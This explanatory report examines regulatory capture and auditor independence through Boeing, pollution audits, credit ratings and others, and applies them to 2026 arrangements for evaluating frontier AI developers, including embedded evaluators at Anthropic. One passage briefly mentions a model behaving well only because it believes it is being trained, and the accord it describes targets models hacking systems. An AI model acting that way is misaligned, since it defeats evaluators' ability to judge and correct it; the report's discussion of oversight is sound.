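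Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug-review deadlines, and David Moss of Harvard Business School proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The book came out of the Tobin Project, a nonprofit research organisation, and Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of it, describes capture as "a rather undisciplined political idea" that the editors wanted to put on a firmer footing. Under their standard, anyone alleging capture has to show three things:

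1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute.
2. That policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry intended this and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

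By this standard, a review can be lenient without being captured, because the testers may lack money or skill. The cut in the White House's review window from 90 days to 30 meets only part of the standard. Some in the industry wanted the shorter window, but it is unclear whether their lobbying caused the cut or whether the public interest required 90 days.

In capture by interest, a company influences a reviewer through something the reviewer wants, such as a future job, a bigger budget or political support. Capture by information happens when the reviewer has to rely on what the company chooses to provide. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies can also gain control by giving an agency more material than it or anyone else can process. In capture by shared outlook, reviewers come to see problems as the company does because they have similar training, move in the same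 circles and want the company's respect. This is the hardest kind to prove under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it may happen without anyone intending it.

The remedy for capture depends on its cause. A ban on taking industry jobs doesn't give reviewers the data they lack, and reviewers who have already decided that the company's engineers know best will defer to them even with better data.

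### Nursing home inspectors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tested whether capture is one thing or several, using data on Australian nursing home inspectors. The study measured the inspectors' attitudes, their past jobs in the industry, their hopes of future ones, and how tough their enforcement was. The attitudes fell into three kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough.

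Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Past jobs did not predict the other two kinds of capture, but hoping for a job in the industry did. However, neither attitudes nor job histories explained much of how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules.

Over time, the tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become more lenient without any inspector changing their mind, although these data don't show why the tougher inspectors left. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on their character or career history, and that restricting job moves between industry and regulator is a poor remedy. This matters for AI testing because many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or could easily do so. Banning them would leave the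 government with fewer skilled testers and might not make the remaining ones stricter.

The study covered many small nursing homes inspected against fixed standards. A frontier AI developer is much larger and better informed than a nursing home, and its testers may have no agreed standard to apply. Aviation is a closer parallel in those respects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

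The Boeing 737 MAX had passed a compulsory review by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees and they reported to its managers, whereas earlier ones had answered more directly to the FAA. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

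*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee, describes what Boeing did not tell its regulator, the FAA, including a 2012 simulator test. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

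In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The original version could move part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. The new one could move it by 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. Key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. That March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials who didn't know about the stronger version agreed.

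Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had told airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need simulator training for the new one, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. It was also racing to catch up with a competing aircraft from Airbus.

Boeing employees who checked the company's work for the FAA reported this kind of pressure. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved something unsafe as a result, but the committee found several cases in which employees acting for the FAA knew of a problem and didn't pass it on.

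The committee blamed production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among these employees, and the company's influence over the FAA. Republican members didn't endorse the report. In one case, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables, which debris from a failing engine could cut. Boeing objected that a redesign would be impractical so late in the programme, and FAA managers overruled their specialists.

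### Was the FAA captured?

Carpenter and Moss's standard leads to different conclusions about different decisions. For MCAS, the FAA's rules already defined the public interest by requiring that any failure able to destroy the aircraft be extremely unlikely. The engineers who approved the system thought it met that requirement because Boeing had given them outdated information. A regulator can be deceived by a company without having become more sympathetic to it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, with most of the money going to airlines and victims' families as compensation. A jury later acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot of fraud.

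The MCAS approval still fits capture by information, because the FAA had set up its work to depend on Boeing to report bad news. The rudder cable decision is a better example of capture in the strict sense, because the FAA's managers knew their specialists' objections and sided with Boeing after it argued against a change.

The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to classify. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on a warning to pilots. Officials may have believed the warning would be enough, but in terms of Scholz's game, the regulator had detected a serious problem and still chose to be flexible.

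### Reforms since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The law also forbids managers to interfere with those employees and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX.

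In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that hold it in place. The next month, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that under Boeing's new structure, managers could still retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA, for example through decisions about pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million, in part because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The colleague had identified the problem, which suggests that some of the checks worked. But the proposed fine was a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. That same month, the FAA said it would let Boeing do some of the final inspections again.

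### The case for delegation

The FAA's defenders point out that it can't do all this work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The government would also struggle to hire people who understood a new aircraft as well as its designers did. Delegation goes back decades, and over that time flying on American airlines has become very safe.

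In January 2020, an official committee that reviewed the MAX's certification concluded that the FAA's system was effective and that delegation should continue. Government engineers might have approved MCAS too, since the optimistic assumption about pilots' reactions was consistent with FAA guidance at the time.

These points are a good defence of delegation in general. But the safety record is weaker evidence for any particular form of it, because aircraft also became safer through better engines, training and accident investigation. The MAX was certified under an arrangement that gave the manufacturer more control than before. Engineers with no stake in Boeing's schedule might still have accepted the four-second assumption, but they would have had less reason to keep quiet about a pilot who took ten seconds.

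AI testing depends even more on the company than aircraft certification does. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas AI testers can't block a release. The FAA also learns from every crash, because investigators recover the wreckage and publish their findings, but nobody reliably investigates each case in which a model helps someone do harm. Delegation that works well in aviation could therefore fail in AI.

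### Conditions for genuine collaboration

The game and the Boeing case suggest four conditions that a collaborative review should meet if it is to be a real check on the company:

1. **Detection.** The reviewer needs a reasonable chance of noticing when the company withholds something, without relying on the company to admit it. AI testers could compare their results with the developer's internal test records, retest the model after release, and give the developer's staff a safe way to report problems.
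2. **Retaliation.** The company must expect to lose something it values if the reviewer catches it. This could be a backstop, meaning a legal or commercial penalty that applies if cooperation fails. The penalty should come in steps, so that officials are willing to use it for a first offence.
3. **Third-party sight.** Someone who depends on neither the company nor the reviewer should see the same evidence. If the results are secret, this could be a cleared outside evaluator who also checks how long the testers had and what the company refused to provide.
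4. **Rotation of staff.** No reviewer should depend for long on the goodwill of one company. The agency should also protect reviewers who raise objections, since the toughest may be the likeliest to leave.

Rotation has the weakest evidence of these conditions. It makes capture by shared outlook less likely, but testers need time to learn how a developer's models work and whom to ask when something looks wrong. An agency could move testers between developers every year or two and keep thorough records to preserve more of that knowledge. Rotation alone would have done little at Boeing, because the company paid all the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA.

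An agency can partly make up for weak detection with stronger retaliation, and vice versa. In Scholz's game, an agency that never forgives needs only an 11% chance of detection, while one that forgives after a single round needs 56%. An AI institute would find it hard never to forgive, because only a few companies make frontier models and it needs access to all of them, so it needs to be good at detection. An institute that can't impose penalties itself could also rely on publicity, by letting outsiders report when a developer withholds access.

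## Reviewers chosen and paid by the companies they review

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. An outside firm has a similar conflict of interest if the company under review chooses it and pays its fee. A reviewer is independent to the extent that it can report a bad result without losing income, access or a future job. An auditor that would lose half its income by failing a client isn't independent, even if it is honest enough to fail the client anyway.

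A reviewer whose pay is secure can still depend on the company it reviews in other ways. CAISI's testers draw government salaries, so a developer can't cut their pay, but it can stop giving them access to its models. A private auditor with a long contract may have secure income and access, but one of its staff may hope to work for the client next year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this subject comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

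Since 1996 Gujarat had required the plants with the most potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor that reported a violation could expect the plant to hire someone else the following year.

The trial covered 473 plants. About half of them, picked at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

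- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the repeat checks.

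The researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system to check the ordinary audits. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The changes reduced these false readings by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%.

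Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same months, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could close a plant or disconnect its electricity, but usually did so only for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Equally honest reports might have changed much less if they had gone to a body without such powers.

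The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. For instance, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might still skip the measurements to save money if nobody repeated them. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI model, because two competent people with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney.

Repeat checks work best against auditors that lie often. If 29% of an auditor's readings are false and a checker repeats five readings chosen at random, the chance of exposing at least one false reading is 1 − 0.71^5, or 82%. But an auditor of an AI model might report 39 test results truthfully and misreport the one that would delay the launch. A checker who repeated one test in five at random would have a 20% chance of picking that one. To deter the lie, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the auditor gained from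 it.

### Garages that test their customers' cars

The old Gujarat system gave auditors a reason to please whoever hired them, and competition can make that reason stronger. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. The law required the test, but drivers chose the garage, and most simply wanted to pass. Garages could not easily win customers by cutting prices because the rules restricted what they could charge.

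Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, presumably because the customer could easily go elsewhere. The first result alone would be weaker evidence, because areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The second directly supports the researchers' explanation by showing that customers left garages over strict tests where they had alternatives.

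Pierce and Snyder's earlier study, *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), found that inspectors who worked at more than one garage passed more cars at lenient garages than at strict ones. As in Gujarat, the same tester's results varied with the employer's circumstances.

Competition among auditors could make reviews easier to pass if AI developers were free to choose among them. Competition normally improves a service because customers choose the better one, but a developer would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so it might prefer a lenient auditor. Drivers choosing a garage for an emissions test have a similar incentive, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. More auditors would still help the public by increasing the supply of skilled people.

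### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings by subscription, but in the 1970s the big agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so researchers could compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds between those years, when one charged borrowers and the other charged investors.

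*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P began charging borrowers. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that brought larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from being generous. That pattern is hard to explain by a general change in S&P's methods.

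The system did far more damage in the market for mortgage securities. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the bundle, called tranches, to investors. The safest tranches were supposed to earn the top rating, AAA. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

One explanation is "ratings shopping", in which a bank gets preliminary opinions from several agencies and pays for the most favourable. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found some support for this in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010). Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if the bank had dropped agencies with less favourable opinions.

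John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang disagreed in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). They studied collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts, often including mortgage tranches. Tranches that two agencies had rated AAA defaulted more often than those with a single rating, although they should have been safer if shopping were the main problem. Griffin and his co-authors think the agencies were "catering", meaning that each relaxed its judgment when its competitor used more generous assumptions. In an earlier study of 916 such securities, Griffin and Tang had found that one agency often made the AAA portion larger than its own model justified, and that the securities with the biggest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

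Requiring companies to disclose every reviewer they approached would expose shopping, because the public could see which reviewers they had rejected. It would do little about catering, because companies don't need to reject anyone when all the reviewers have become lenient.

Another defence of the rating agencies is that they misjudged the housing market, as almost everyone did. Their data came from years without a nationwide fall in American house prices. Ordinary corporate borrowers also paid for their own ratings, and those ratings didn't collapse in the same way, so bad models explain part of the failure. But the banks selling mortgage securities were few, large and frequent customers, and an agency that lost one lost a lot of business. Auditors of frontier AI have even fewer potential customers.

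The prospect of a job can have a similar effect to a fee. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but did not do the same for the other companies they covered. This is stronger evidence about the effect of future jobs than the Australian nursing home study provided.

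### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

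1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
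4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these teams and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms more drily as "police yourselves".

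The third commitment resembles the old Gujarat system. Companies must "partner with" an external auditor, according to the wire report in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), so each company selects its own. The reported terms don't say who pays, but it is probably the company. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, whereas reports under the old Gujarat system went to a regulator. The reported terms don't require the company to show the report to the government or the public.

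A board committee is still better than nothing, because its members don't run the launch and may be personally embarrassed or sued if they ignore a written warning. But directors have a duty to the company, so they are poorly placed to protect the public when its interests conflict with the company's.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, replaces xAI on the December list. By the same date, the companies are to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still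 voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that hasn't started reviewing anything.

People who sell audits have made some of the more specific criticisms of the accord. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. She complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a judgment on the whole system. It might even have helped design the controls it was assessing.

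Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain from rules that sent more business to established firms, but their argument fits what happened among the garages, where a strict tester was likely to lose customers to a lenient one.

### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

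Embedded evaluators have continuing access to a company, similar to an employee's, whereas an annual audit gives outsiders only a brief look after the company has had time to prepare. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting such a team whether or not its competitors did.

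In short external tests, the company decides what to hand over to evaluators. Embedded evaluators, who can read internal documents and talk to engineers, have a better chance of learning that a tool is missing or that a worrying result never reached the final report. They also see decisions made months before release, when those decisions are easier to change. But people who share an office with the engineers every day may come to see problems as the engineers do.

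#### Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

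Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither yet existed. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore has at least two business relationships with the company it evaluates, and a harsh report could damage both.

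Accenture's size gives it some protection. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The firm could afford to lose that, but the people running its evaluation business might not be able to, and they would decide how to word a finding.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar protection, since the energy company Enron provided well under 1% of its worldwide revenue in 2000, but it wasn't enough. Enron paid Andersen $52 million that year, about half of it for consulting, and mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the work in 2001. Enron collapsed later that year.

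#### METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit evaluation group that had already reviewed several of its risk reports from outside the company. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

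METR will publish its own assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up the right to veto them but can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

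This last term lets METR object without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic removed a damaging test result and called it architectural information, METR couldn't publish the result, but it could say that the redaction was unjustified and had affected its conclusion. METR raised a minor objection in a review earlier in 2026, when it went through each of five redactions and pointed out that one labelled as intellectual property contained none, although the information was commercially sensitive.

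Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says the company wants evaluators with expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it believes it is being trained. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and the company is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

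These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Whether Accenture meets them is a matter of how one interprets the word "depend". The consulting firm as a whole could survive without Anthropic, but many of its staff now use Anthropic's product at work.

OpenAI has started its own programme. In November it announced its first embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

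### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) supports embedding evaluators at every frontier developer, but only on certain terms.

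Under these terms, a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control. Developers should give access to several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and to publish findings after a time-limited redaction process. They should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, except to customers' data. They also need protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.

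Accenture's arrangement seems to fail the condition on other business, if being the largest user of Claude Code counts as significant. METR's arrangement comes much closer to meeting the conditions as written. Its published terms include wide access and editorial control, but they don't specify what would happen to the evaluators' access after a report that angered Anthropic.

The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. For example, evaluators state whether the developer exercised financial or organisational control over them, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, SecureBio and another research group, Transluce, were early adopters.

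A checklist like this makes it easier to compare evaluations and harder to leave out an awkward fact by accident. But nobody outside the evaluation has to verify the answers, and a developer that dislikes the standard can hire an evaluator that doesn't use it. The letter concedes that "far more work" is needed, and that embedded evaluators should add to other kinds of oversight, not replace them.

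### Is METR independent?

Anthropic chose METR, which has perhaps the best reputation of any evaluator in the field, and critics still objected. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges answered no. The essay, published a month before Anthropic announced METR's detailed terms, makes several objections.

The first concerns friendship. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Friendship makes an honest report personally harder to write, and no contract can fix that. But it isn't proof of leniency, and Gyges offers no case in which it changed a finding.

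Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. Six people can't watch a company that size. They can examine its most important safety arguments, which may be all they are trying to do, but the public shouldn't assume they would notice a problem nobody had pointed them to. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was similarly outnumbered.

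METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Some of this use is unavoidable, because nobody can test a model without using it, and a government tester would want free use too. Free use is more like income when the evaluator uses the models for its other research.

Gyges then traces METR's donations. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has largely stopped taking money directly from Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that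 the money would reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

This chain is weaker evidence than a direct payment would be. A donor would have to care about the value of its Anthropic investment, learn of a damaging METR report, and persuade an intermediary to cut the next grant. The same donors have spent heavily on warning about AI risk, so they might welcome a tough report. But METR would be easier to trust if the public didn't have to guess its donors' motives.

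Revocable access may be the most serious of these problems, though Gyges treats it as the least. A bank can't tell its government supervisor to leave, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. Doing so after a critical report would look terrible, which gives METR some protection. But Anthropic could avoid that embarrassment by letting the arrangement expire, or by giving the most interesting work to a more sympathetic evaluator.

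METR's main defence is its record. Earlier in 2026, while METR still needed Anthropic's permission to see confidential material, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic in writing, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a finding threatened to stop a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

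Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about AI and academic conflicts of interest, made a broader complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that assessed oil companies. METR's own policy has a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

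*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, whose employment question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left last month, or who has a job offer from the company, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

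This had already happened during METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, when one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The form still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. But the study of credit analysts suggests that disclosure isn't enough, because the bias appeared before the analysts left and only in ratings of the company that hired them. The evaluator could have stepped aside when the talks began. That would take one person off an evaluation team for a few weeks, a much smaller loss than a general ban on hiring people from industry would cause.

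Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor that competes with OpenAI would have an interest in a harsh review rather than a lenient one, which also threatens accuracy.

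Future access is the hardest of these gaps to close. An evaluator can answer every question on the form correctly and still soften its report so that the company will invite it back.

Evaluators with no connection to the industry would have fewer of these conflicts, but skilled ones are scarce, and an independent evaluator who missed a serious flaw would be no use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. It therefore matters whether better arrangements could make the existing experts freer to report what they find.

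### The AI arrangements and the Gujarat remedies

The table compares these arrangements with the changes in the Gujarat trial. It adds a column for who can act on a bad result, because the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator with real powers.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who repeats the checks | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a rule | The regulator |
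| Gujarat, trial | Chance | A central pool | Independent technical staff, on a random sample | The regulator |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | Nobody, under the reported terms | The company and its board committee |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No published arrangement | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; Anthropic may supply free use of models | No routine arrangement | Anthropic; METR can publish |
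| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The company, among evaluators it doesn't own or govern | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on findings | Several evaluators, who may publish disagreements | The company, with its board and the public informed |
| CAISI and UK AISI | The government, if the company agrees to a test | Taxpayers | Each other, on some models | The company |

None of the AI arrangements assigns evaluators at random. Doing so would be difficult with so few evaluators, particularly in specialised fields such as biology, which might have only two or three candidates. Choosing at random between even two qualified evaluators would still help, because neither could win the next contract by being lenient on this one. The draw would have to exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest, and someone other than the developer would have to run it.

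Central payment would be easier. If each developer paid 0.1% of its revenue into a common fund, Anthropic's share for the third quarter of 2026 would have been $17 million. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year to employ, that would support an organisation of METR's size for a year, with some money left over. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding, and it could start a fund with its competitors without waiting for Congress. The companies would need to give up control over who received the money, because otherwise they would still be paying their own reviewers, only less directly.

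American accounting reform suggests that repeat checks can help even if companies still choose and pay their auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which every year inspects a sample of each large firm's audits. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for it. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result agrees with the Gujarat trial.

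For AI, CAISI or UK AISI could repeat a random fifth of each private evaluator's tests and publish how often the results differed. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model the evaluator tested, along with its tools and settings. Some results would differ without any bias, since models can give different answers to the same question and a second team may be better at drawing out a model's abilities. But if one evaluator's errors consistently favoured the company that paid it, the pattern would show up after enough tests, as the cluster of readings just below the legal limit did in Gujarat.

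## Voluntary schemes that became rubber stamps, and one that did not

The law required Gujarat's plants to have an auditor, though they could choose which one. In a voluntary scheme, the company decides whether to be reviewed at all. Four American voluntary schemes, in banking, chemicals, pollution control and nuclear power, have left enough evidence to judge them. The first three mostly failed to restrain their members, with one important exception in the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme probably made plants safer.

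### The SEC and the investment banks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the trading of shares and bonds in the United States. In the early 2000s it had power over the brokerages that big investment banks owned, but no agency had clear legal power over their parent companies. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise whole banking groups, including the parent companies, and five banks with no other overall supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

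The banks had two reasons to join, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). First, a member's brokerage could use mathematical models to calculate its required capital, which usually gave a lower figure than the standard rule. (Capital is what a firm owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses.) Second, the European Union was about to restrict foreign financial groups that had no overall supervisor at home. American law didn't require the banks to join, but staying out would have been expensive in Europe.

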